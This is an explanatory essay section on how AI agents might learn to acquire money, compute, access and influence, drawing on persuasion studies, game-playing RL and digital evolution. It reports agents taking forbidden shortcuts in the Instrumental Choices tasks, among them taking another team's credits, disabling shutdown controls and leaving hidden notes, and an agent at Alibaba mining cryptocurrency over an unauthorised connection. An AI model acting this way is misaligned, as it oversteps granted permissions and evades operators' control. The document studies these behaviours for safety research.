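An agent can gain influence one conversation at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a conversation in money donated. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate some or all of it to Save the Children. A text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with a control conversation about something else. Conversations with eighteen professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity, increased it by 6.6 pence.

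These gains add up across people, so at that rate a hundred conversations with the AI would raise about £21 more than a hundred control conversations. A single conversation can also partly pay off, because a participant could give a few pence more without giving the whole pound. However, as with Vending-Bench, the researchers gave the AI the goal of raising money.

In experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive impact rose with the logarithm of the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached expert debaters. That limit changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. More claims may persuade better because they give the AI more chances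 to find the argument that convinces a particular person. Returns would then diminish, as they do for the software agent's repeated drafts.

Influence also wears off. When the researchers contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. In the donation study, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to give after about four and a half months. Money in an account keeps its value far better. An agent that needs people's support at the end of a long plan would have to keep persuading them or wait until late in the plan to persuade them.

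Brief and hidden attempts at influence have much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks it moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

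More exposure to the hidden arguments didn't clearly shift users' opinions more. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion the chatbot would find. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Users of the persuasive version were also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. An agent whose reward depends on users coming back could therefore easily lose reward at first by covertly influencing them.

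Velez and colleagues converted their results into votes by counting support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in favour and everything else as a vote against. The open conversation moved 21% of votes in the intended direction, while the hidden campaign moved about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero in this study.

A majority vote adds a threshold to these graded effects. Suppose an agent needs five votes on a committee of nine, and each member it wins over will certainly vote for its proposal. Each supporter's value depends on how the remaining members would vote.

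| Members won over | The rest always vote no | The rest each have a 20% chance of voting yes | The rest each have a 50% chance of voting yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 5.6% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 34.5% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 67.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With firm opponents, persuading four members achieves no more than persuading none. With a mostly hostile committee, each supporter up to the fourth adds more than the one before, from fewer than 4 points for the first to about 33 for the fourth. With an undecided committee, the first supporter adds almost 14 points and later ones add less. The voting rule is the same in every column, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether influence helps step by step. For the same reason, a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election but would make no difference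 in a lopsided one.

### Buying one resource with another

An agent that can trade resources may be able to lower a threshold. For example, it might rent the 25 chips it needs to run the trillion-parameter model instead of buying them. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, every $75 would buy an hour of use. The agent would still need enough money for all 25 chips at once, but that would be a modest sum.

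Trading can also hinder gradual learning. If the agent is saving for a software licence that costs $10,000, the first $9,999 contributes nothing to the task that needs the licence. If it gives up, it will have lost time but can still spend the money on something else, whereas giving up on gaining access with only half a password may leave it with nothing.

In the table below, "measured" marks results from the experiments described above, and "reasoned" marks entries that rest on arithmetic or argument.

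| | Money | Compute | Access | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it divisible? | Yes (reasoned) | Yes, token by token (measured), but whole chips are lumpy (reasoned) | One credential is not, but a collection of systems is (reasoned) | Yes, conversation by conversation (reasoned) |
| Does a small amount help? | Only if the task allows purchases or rewards profit (reasoned) | Often in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, but not past the usual budget on HealthBench (measured) | Only if the first system reached is useful in itself (reasoned) | Open persuasion has a clear effect, hidden persuasion very little (measured) |
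| What does the first unit cost? | Working time, and often an outlay on stock (reasoned) | The effort of a request (reasoned) | Time and the risk of detection (reasoned) | Some goodwill, if the persuasion is hidden (measured) |
| Does it compound? | Yes, until demand or capacity runs out (reasoned) | Only through something else, such as earnings (reasoned) | Yes, if one system leads to another (reasoned) | Effects on attitudes mostly faded within 5 to 10 months (measured) |
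| Where are the thresholds? | Prices, minimum purchases and bankruptcy (reasoned) | At least 30 million tokens for The Last Ones (measured); enough memory for a large model (reasoned) | Completing the whole route, which one model never did on Zero Energy and two newer ones did in every completed run (measured) | A majority, if the other votes are predictable (reasoned) |

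## Resource gathering in games and digital evolution

Finding out what an agent will learn requires training agents under different reward rules and comparing the results, because a payoff curve only describes what a resource is worth. Strategy games suit these experiments because the computer counts every unit of gold or iron and the researchers set the reward. These games are also an easy case, because the designers made gold and iron matter for winning and the rules let players gather as much as they can.

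### Gold in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. Heroes gather gold and spend it on items that make them stronger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training.

OpenAI's researchers cared about winning but also rewarded many smaller events. Each hero earned 5 points for a win, 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience, so at the start of a game 833 gold was worth as much as a win. The reward for gold shrank by 40% every ten minutes, and after half an hour a hero needed about 3,860 gold to match a win. OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward, so heroes gained only by gathering more than their opponents. Unlike the safe kind of shaping, this scheme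 let a hero keep its reward after spending or losing the gold.

The rewards for gold probably mattered so much because the agent discounted later rewards steeply. In the standard version of OpenAI's smaller experiments, a reward three minutes away counted for about 37% of its value, and a win half an hour away counted for about 1/22,000 of its value. A hero that gathered gold in the opening minutes was therefore rewarded immediately for the gold but got almost no credit for the eventual win.

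In one small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all partial credit and rewarded only the result. They also discounted future rewards less, so that a win half an hour away kept about 60% of its value. The agent reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, random play rates 0, a hand-written program that can defeat beginners rates about 100, and the version that beat the champions rates 254. But the agent learned much more slowly than one with the usual partial credit.

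The agent mostly played against itself here, so exploration was not a barrier to winning. Every finished game has a winner, however badly both sides play, so there is always some success to reinforce. The software agent has no such opponent, so it can fail its tests on every attempt and have no success to reinforce.

The agent trained only on results played less effectively early in the game, but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This may be because value estimates spread credit for winning backwards from the final fights, and that credit had not yet reached the opening. Berner and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also changed the discounting and removed every partial reward at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the reward for gold.

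The training also made gold easier to learn about by having a hand-written script buy items in a roughly fixed order. The agent never had to discover that gold could buy anything. If it had controlled the purchases too, gold would have been useless until the agent learned to spend it well.

When OpenAI gave the agent control of new actions, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use one, so it never found the few situations where that action would have helped. An agent can give up on the two-part tool in the same way.

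### A running score in StarCraft II

StarCraft II players mine minerals and gas, build a base and an army, and win by destroying all the opponent's buildings. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained agents against the game's easiest built-in opponent under two reward rules. One gave 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The other rewarded increases in the game's running score, which adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. No agent learned to win a single game under either rule.

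When it was rewarded only for the game's result, the most successful agent learned to avoid losing. It played a side whose buildings can fly, and it lifted them out of the enemy's reach until the 30-minute limit ended the game in a draw. The agent was unable to win, and a draw was worth one point more than a loss.

When the reward was the running score, most agents let their first workers keep mining and built nothing else. Training another worker didn't change the score at first, because the minerals spent on it became a unit that counted towards the score. The worker would raise the score later by mining. But an agent early in training that experiments with its workers is likely to interrupt their mining, which reduces income immediately. The agents learned to leave the workers alone, even though a larger workforce would have earned a higher score.

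Among the smaller games that Vinyals and colleagues built, two separate gathering a resource from using it. In one, the reward was the total amount of minerals and gas collected. In the other, the agent earned reward only for each marine (a basic soldier) it trained, which first required collecting resources and building supply depots and a barracks.

| Player | Average resources collected | Average marines built |
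| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| Best of many random networks | 2,318 | 8 |
| Best trained agent for each game | 3,978 | 6 |
| Novice human | 6,880 | 138 |
| Professional human | 7,566 | 133 |

In the first game, the best agent collected 53% as much as the professional, but in the second, the best trained agent built less than 5% as many marines as the professional. That agent did slightly worse than the best of many untrained networks with random settings. Once a player has a barracks, the payoff is incremental because each marine adds to the reward. The agents had trouble with the earlier stages, which earned nothing. The two games differ in other ways, so the unrewarded stages may not account for the whole gap.

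Even in the first game, which rewarded every unit of minerals, only one of the three network designs learned to train more workers and assign them to mining. It collected about 19% more than the next best design. The other two did not learn to make this investment, although it would have increased their total reward within the same episode.

Whether an agent can learn from a reward for winning alone depends on how often it can win early in training. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that a win-or-loss reward worked about as well as a hand-designed one against easy opponents, but rather poorly at difficulty level 7. The paper also found that an agent rewarded for the game's score could miss a good chance to attack the enemy base, and so its best opportunity to win.

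In a simpler strategy game, such rewards can easily compete with the goal of winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) gave agents 10 points for winning and 1 for each resource they harvested, so ten harvests were worth a win. The paper notes that agents could earn more from other useful behaviour than from winning, so it recorded wins and losses separately.

These early failures in StarCraft II did not last. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) lists StarCraft among the games in which agents trained through self-play had reached superhuman performance.

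### Twelve steps to a diamond

In Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond must first cut wood, make tools, dig stone, smelt iron and make an iron pickaxe. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained an agent called DreamerV3 to do this without human examples. DreamerV3 learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on the predicted results.

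The agent earned 1 point the first time in an episode that it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. It also gained or lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it gained or lost. The item rewards gave partial credit for progress toward the diamond, but collecting more of the same item earned nothing directly. For example, a furnace takes eight cobblestones, but only the first earned a point. The agent had to learn to collect the rest because of what it could make with them.

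Within 100 million steps, all ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond. Three other learning methods received the same milestone rewards and never found any. Their average scores were 5.1, 6.3 and 7.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3, so even the weakest method usually obtained several of the items leading to a diamond. The milestone rewards helped all four methods make early progress, but success at the later stages also depended on how well the agent learned from rare events. By the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

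Hafner and colleagues did not train an agent with a reward for the diamond alone, so there is no measure of how much the milestone rewards contributed. Such an agent would very likely have failed, because agents rarely reached a diamond even with the milestone rewards.

Later agents have relied more on recordings of people playing. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of human play without letting it practise in the game. It first learned to imitate the players, then improved by reinforcement learning within its own predictions of the game, with a reward for completing each of 20 smaller tasks. During tests, a fixed list told it which task to attempt next. The gain from reinforcement learning over imitation alone was larger at the harder milestones.

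An agent called Mirror can learn without rewards. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, first trained a video model on 2,946 hours of human gameplay. From the agent's current view, this model generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next. A second model, which starts with no information about the controls, predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. The agent tries them and learns from the results which actions lead to which changes.

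When Mirror fails to mine its first block, the video model keeps generating the same next step until random variation in the agent's actions produces the right action. The agent can therefore learn one step at a time. In the six-step request, if the agent with a 10% chance at each step could stay at each step until it succeeded, it would need 60 tries on average instead of a million attempts.

| Agent | Rewards | Human recordings | Result |
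| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Twelve milestones | None | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Twenty smaller tasks | Video and actions | Iron pickaxes in 29%, diamonds in 0.7% |
| Mirror with recorded actions (2026) | None | Video and actions | Diamonds in 5.5% |
| Mirror without recorded actions (2026) | None | Video only | Iron pickaxes in 15.6%, no diamonds yet |

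The rows don't rank the learning methods fairly, because DreamerV3 had 30-minute episodes with simplified crafting and faster digging, while the others had an hour and the ordinary controls. Both versions of Mirror also used a hand-written program that chose the next subgoal based on the agent's inventory and health. Mirror shows that an agent can learn to gather wood, stone and iron even though none of them earns it any reward. But people decided which steps were worth taking and in what order.

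Milestones remain a common way to measure progress. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), for example, scores its agent by adding up rewards for items on the way to the diamond.

Language models can now find diamonds far more often, with the help of ready-made tools for actions such as mining a particular kind of block. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models an hour of game time and used 22 milestones only to score them. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs when the tools could use only what the agent had seen. The largest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so in 72%. When the tools could also locate ore hidden underground, the mid-sized models succeeded in 76% to 94% of runs.

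The diamond was equally useful in both versions, so the difference came from the difficulty of finding it. Yi and colleagues also compared two kinds of task. In one, each stage depended on the previous one, so an agent that could not find a resource was stuck. In the other, the agent's goal was to collect as many kinds of item as possible, in any order, and a missing resource affected only the items that needed it. In this second kind of task, revealing hidden ore raised the number of items that depended on underground resources by 27% to 93%, but changed the number made from surface materials by between −5% and +20%.

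### Tools without a reward for tools

Baker and colleagues had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. The agents received no reward for using these objects and no guidance on how to use them. At each step, hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, and neither team earned any reward during that time.

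At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

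The reward for staying hidden probably let the hiders learn to build their first shelters in stages, since moving boxes could raise their reward before they had built a perfect shelter. A badly placed box that kept the whole team out of sight for 20 more steps raised the team's reward by 40 points, even if a seeker found them later. Moving boxes before the seekers were released did not directly reduce the hiders' reward, although it used time they could have spent getting away.

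The hiders also benefited from the seekers' weaknesses. A shelter that a seeker could enter with a ramp was still useful until the seekers learned to use ramps. After that, the shelter was less useful, and the hiders had more to gain from locking the ramps. Each side faced a problem only slightly harder than the one it had just solved, much as the easier graphs prepared a language model for the harder ones.

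Some of these strategies may still have had thresholds. A seeker might need only one unlocked box to ride, so locking most of the boxes gave only partial protection. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues attribute this to teams of one or two hiders often running out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

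This progress also needed a great deal of experience. With the standard amount of data per update, the agents took 132 million episodes to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. With a quarter as much data per update, or less, they never reached it. When Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation in the environment, fewer stages appeared, and some agents settled on simpler strategies.

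Hide-and-seek is the closest of these games to instrumental resource acquisition. The hiders took control of objects and kept them from the seekers because this helped them stay hidden. It is also the only one of these cases in which the agents found a use for a resource that the game's physics allowed but the designers had not expected.

### Evolution with and without intermediate rewards

The clearest comparison of reward rules comes from digital evolution, a different kind of learning. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied small computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for energy. A program with more energy can run more instructions and so copy itself faster. The first programs could only copy themselves.

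A program could speed up its supply of energy by evolving any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled the rate, and the most complex, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they agree. A program earned nothing for an answer with even one wrong digit. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

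| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- |
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Removing one or two intermediate rewards made little difference, and the gap between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. Removing all eight stopped EQU from evolving at all, even though the populations with a reward only for EQU tried more programs, averaging about 21.5 million different ones against 12.2 million in those with all nine rewards.

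The simpler functions helped because EQU could reuse their parts. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. No particular function was essential. Each of the eight was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to EQU, so there were many routes and the rewards only had to support one of them.

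Some routes to EQU went through a loss before the gain. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, 111 mutational steps led to EQU. Of these, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. One harmful mutation destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's rate of reproduction. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so that mutation had been necessary in that program. They found the same in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU.

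Only two programs ever carried that combination of mutations, and one of them had a descendant with EQU before natural selection eliminated the line. A population of 3,600 programs can test many risky mutations at once, and a failure mainly harms the program that carries the mutation. With a policy gradient, by contrast, a failed attempt makes the whole policy less likely to repeat it.

Opponents can matter in digital evolution, as they did in hide-and-seek. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later study of self-replicating programs, attributes the rise of complex traits partly to species evolving in response to each other.

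### Changing only the payoff curve

None of these experiments changed only the payoff curve for a resource. Lenski and colleagues came closest, because they kept the programs, mutation rates and reward for EQU the same. But they varied which skills earned energy, while the value of each extra unit of energy stayed the same. Removing the simpler rewards also lowered the maximum energy a program could earn. The Dota 2 experiment changed the discounting as well as the rewards, and the experiments with hidden ore in Minecraft changed how hard a resource was to find.

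A cleaner test would vary how heroes buy strength in a game like Dota 2, while rewarding agents only for winning and letting them choose their own purchases. In one version, every 10 gold could buy a little strength. In another, the same total strength would come in a single item costing 1,000 gold. In a third, the hero would have to buy a heavy, useless part before it could buy the part that made it stronger. Researchers could then measure how often agents in each version learned to gather gold, and how much they gathered.

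The designers of Dota 2 intend heroes to collect gold, so such a test would still not measure what an agent loses by taking something it is not supposed to have, such as an administrator's password.

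## When a language model already knows the strategy

The agents that played Dota 2 and StarCraft II began training with no information about what gold or minerals were for. Before its first episode, a language model has already been trained on many accounts of people applying for grants, asking for bigger budgets, borrowing a colleague's login and persuading committees. This training changes how often the model tries to get a resource, but not what the resource is worth in a given task.

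### One plan instead of six guesses

An agent that chose at random needed a million attempts on average to complete the six-step request, because it had to guess each step separately. A language model's later choices depend on its earlier ones, because what it has written stays in the text it is working from. If it writes at the start of an episode that it will ask for more computing time, it is then likely to look for the right form and approver, since that is what usually follows in human writing.

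Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model decides to make the request in only 2% of episodes but completes it half the time when it does. It then succeeds in 1% of episodes, or once every 100 episodes on average. The weight that matters most is now the log-odds of deciding to make the request. The gradient of the average reward with respect to that weight is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.0098, about 11,000 times the random agent's gradient on its first step. With the earlier step size of 0.5, one success raises the chance of making the request from 2% to about 3.2%. If training compares attempts in groups of eight, about 8% of the groups contain both a success and a failure, compared with one in 125,000 for the random agent.

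The payoff is still all-or-nothing. Like the agent that gets each step right 70% of the time, the model with a plan can learn to make the request without partial credit, even though it rarely starts the plan.

Prior training also helps within each step. A language model that chose 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be picking one of 10^250 possible messages. A model trained on human text can write a usable request on its first try. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team about an agent called ROME, describes a training method built around this ability. The method treats everything the model writes between one tool use and the next as a single action, because most individual tokens have no effect outside the model.

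### How low the starting chance can be

The more attempts a model makes in training, the lower a strategy's initial chance of success can be for it to still turn up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). For a 95% chance of at least one success, pN must be about 3. A strategy that works once in 100 attempts will probably turn up within 300 attempts, and one that works three times in 100,000 will probably turn up within 100,000.

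Developers deliberately give their agents a workable starting point before reinforcement learning. In ROME's reinforcement learning, an attempt earned positive reward only if it passed every test. Before that stage, the developers trained the model on about 500 billion tokens of software tasks and other material, and then on about 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour from stronger "teacher" models working in simulated environments. They then trained it to imitate about a million selected examples.

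The developers also chose the tasks to suit the model. *Let It Flow* describes a pool of about 60,000 candidate tasks. The developers estimated each task's difficulty from the pass rates of several strong models and of ROME itself after imitation training. They kept about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty, which were likely to give a mix of successes and failures.

None of this was meant to teach ROME to gather resources. But if a model's training text also describes ways of getting money or access, those strategies get a similar head start, whether or not the developers want that.

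### Planning within one episode

In these examples, the strategy still became common because it earned reward, which led training to change the network's weights. An agent can also discover a strategy by planning, without changing its weights. It predicts where several courses of action would lead and takes the one that looks best, so it may act on a strategy that training never rewarded.

Training taught a learner to avoid the two-part tool because the learner rarely got the second half. An agent that has read the rules can see that both halves together bring 42 instead of 40. It compares complete plans, so the initial loss doesn't deter it.

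The agent's predictions can be wrong, however. Starting on the tool is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of finishing is above 71%. An agent that believes its chance is 90% expects to earn 41.3, so it starts. If its real chance is 50%, it earns 38.5 on average, 1.5 less than it would have earned without the tool. Training would gradually correct this mistake, but an agent with fixed weights may repeat it in every new episode. Planning removes the need for an earlier reward but requires a good estimate of what the strategy will earn.

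An agent can also use trial and error within an episode. A language model can reread its failed tries and avoid repeating them. If the six-step request allowed retries at each step, a model that never repeated a wrong option would finish in 33 tries on average and 60 at most, without any training update.

Planning and training can also work in sequence. If a planned attempt succeeds, the policy gradient update reinforces it just as it would reinforce a success found by chance. The plan produces the first success, which is the hardest part for an undirected learner, and training can then reinforce the strategy until the model uses it without much planning.

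It is difficult to tell from outside which process produced an action. Researchers can test a finished model in a new situation with its weights fixed, so its actions cannot result from reward during the test. But its developer has usually trained it by reinforcement learning on many other tasks, and an action that looks planned may be a habit carried over from one of them.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on each one, alongside a matched control that lacked only the supposed cause. One incident involved an OpenAI agent that entered Australian government health portals. In the rebuilt version, the browser held a saved sign-in, and five models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, compared with none of the 30 control sessions. The models needed no practice on this portal before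 using the access they found, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they weighed the benefits or just carried on with the task.

### Strategies that a model knows but doesn't use

Knowing a strategy helps a model in training only if the model sometimes acts on it. Suppose the model with the plan would still complete the six-step request half the time it tried, but it tries in only one episode in a million because it treats such requests as improper. It then succeeds once in two million episodes, less often than the random agent does at the start of training, so the exploration barrier returns even though the model knows what to do.

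A mistaken belief can have the same effect. If the model thinks that extra computing time won't help, it has no reason to request it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. Similarly, the agents in Dota 2 stopped trying a new action before they found the situations where it was useful.

This kind of barrier may be less stable than ignorance. A more urgent task doesn't make an agent better at guessing six steps, but a model that knows the steps and normally declines to take them could start as soon as the instructions change or the approved method fails. An experiment with ten language models tested how much such changes matter.

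### Seven tasks with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave AI agents seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The agents worked in a computer terminal, where they could explore documents, logs and tools. The instructions stated the goal but didn't point to the shortcut.

| The agent's task | The shortcut |
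| --- | --- |
| Get an audit report on a ledger validated | Transfer funds into a restricted reserve |
| Prevent a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use another account with higher priority |
| Continue a software release during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
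| Save the results of a training run before a shutdown | Disable the shutdown controls |
| Submit an analysis before its computer is retired | Interfere with the retirement or the submission process |
| Resolve support requests and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

The first three shortcuts involve money, compute or access, while most of the others involve avoiding shutdown or getting round a control. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call them all "instrumental convergence behaviour" for brevity, but accept that some are just shortcuts and that the label doesn't explain why a model took one.

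Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, which makes 168 samples per model and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%. In the table below, the counts for the baseline and the blocked route are published figures, and the others are derived from the published differences between conditions and the total of 86.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 samples | Rate |
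| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

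The cleanest test of whether the shortcut's usefulness mattered compares the two conditions in which it was permitted, because reluctance to break rules can't explain a difference between them. The models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points over the baseline. Models completed 98.9% of the valid samples when the official route was open, so a shortcut could add almost nothing to their chance of success. The shortcut was the only way to finish when that route was blocked. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

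This is roughly what we would expect if models respond to how much a shortcut would help them within the task. However, the tasks that blocked the official route also gave the agent a way around the block, so the size of the effect depends on how easy the workaround was to find and use.

The budget task shows how a model can clear a threshold in one step. The platform team was 900 credits short. The agent could reduce the gap to 500 by scaling back the team's own services, but an extension would take 72 hours and the service would slow down in six. GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and recorded the problem as resolved. It didn't need to take 50 credits first and learn from the result. GPT-5.5 could have used the same strategy, but it reported that the transfer required approval from the finance department and left the task unfinished.

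A review of the 86 cases, done mostly by other AI models, found evidence in 83 that the model took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to its task in writing. In 69, it had opened a policy or other document marking the boundary before crossing it. This order of events fits discovery within an episode, in which a model tries the approved method, fails and looks for another. But a habit of working around obstacles, learned in earlier training, would produce much the same record. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests.

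They describe the behaviour as relatively rare. The total of 86 includes 18 cases in which the shortcut was permitted. The behaviour was rarer still in the four conditions that clearly forbade the shortcut but left the official route open, where models took it in 17 of 840 samples, or 2.0%.

The rates also differed between models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models together took it in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks (the budget shortfall, the software release and the analysis) accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The budget task directly involved resources, but the other two tasks that did are not in this group. The results therefore don't show a general tendency to seek resources, even in the models that took the shortcut most often.

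In a follow-up on those three tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples when the official route was blocked. A general reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a more specific rule in the instructions. Leaving the shortcut in place but letting the agent complete the task honestly by reporting the obstacle also reduced it to 4 of 18, and 14 of the 18 samples then ended with an accepted report. The number of samples is small, but the results support the idea that a model's willingness to use a known strategy can change quickly without further training.

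### From rare behaviour to training signal

A behavior too rare to show up in an evaluation can still occur often enough for training to reinforce it. If a model takes no shortcuts in 168 samples, its true rate on the same mix of tasks and conditions could still be as high as about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 examples in 100,000 training attempts. If those examples earned more reward than the alternatives, training could make shortcuts common.

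That could happen in the blocked condition. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not train any models, but suppose a developer used such tasks for training and rewarded completion without checking how the agent achieved it. Every honest attempt would earn 0, and only shortcuts could earn 1. Training would teach a model that sometimes took the shortcut to take it more often, but would have no success to reinforce in a model that never took it, even if that model knew how the shortcut worked.

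When the official route is open, honest attempts nearly always succeed, so the same reward would barely favour the shortcut. A developer could therefore remove most of the incentive to take the shortcut by discarding tasks that have no honest solution, or by rewarding the model for accurately reporting that a task can't be done.

The tests so far compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of training on human text. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by He, Li and colleagues, is about whether language models based on reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, tests such behaviour more directly than most earlier work, but is narrow and mixes tests of what models can do with tests of what they tend to do.

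Comparing models trained by different methods is informative only if little else differs between them. Models from different developers may also differ in their training text, refusal rules and training tasks. A stronger test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning, and measure how often each copy tries to acquire resources at several points in training. If the rate was already high before the first reward, the model got the strategy from text. If it rose only in the copies whose attempts had been rewarded, training updates would be the better explanation.

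### The mining incident at Alibaba

The ROME project also produced an apparent real case of resource acquisition. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack. But the alerts recurred across several runs, and the team's records showed that the traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors for mining.

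The researchers wrote that the model had not been asked to do any of this and did not need to do it to complete the tasks. They called the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but did not explain what goal the actions served.

The press reported the story in March 2026. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* said the research team and Alibaba had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to long-standing warnings about convergent instrumental goals. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* repeated a suggestion that reinforcement learning had encouraged ROME to explore action sequences that brought "rewards".

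Within days, a post on X that readers attributed to the Alibaba team gave a different explanation. According to the post, a model doing a security audit had to investigate unusually high processor use on a server. It went beyond its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". If that account is right, the mining was not instrumental resource acquisition, because the model was not trying to get money for some further purpose.

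The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. A security audit would explain why mining came up, though a model that invents evidence for its own investigation is still doing something nobody asked for. It's less clear how a simulated miner would explain the connection to an outside computer. A reply in *sfv's shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the agent might have installed malware by accident, since the connection would have been far more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud. This is speculation, but it explains the connection better than the audit does.

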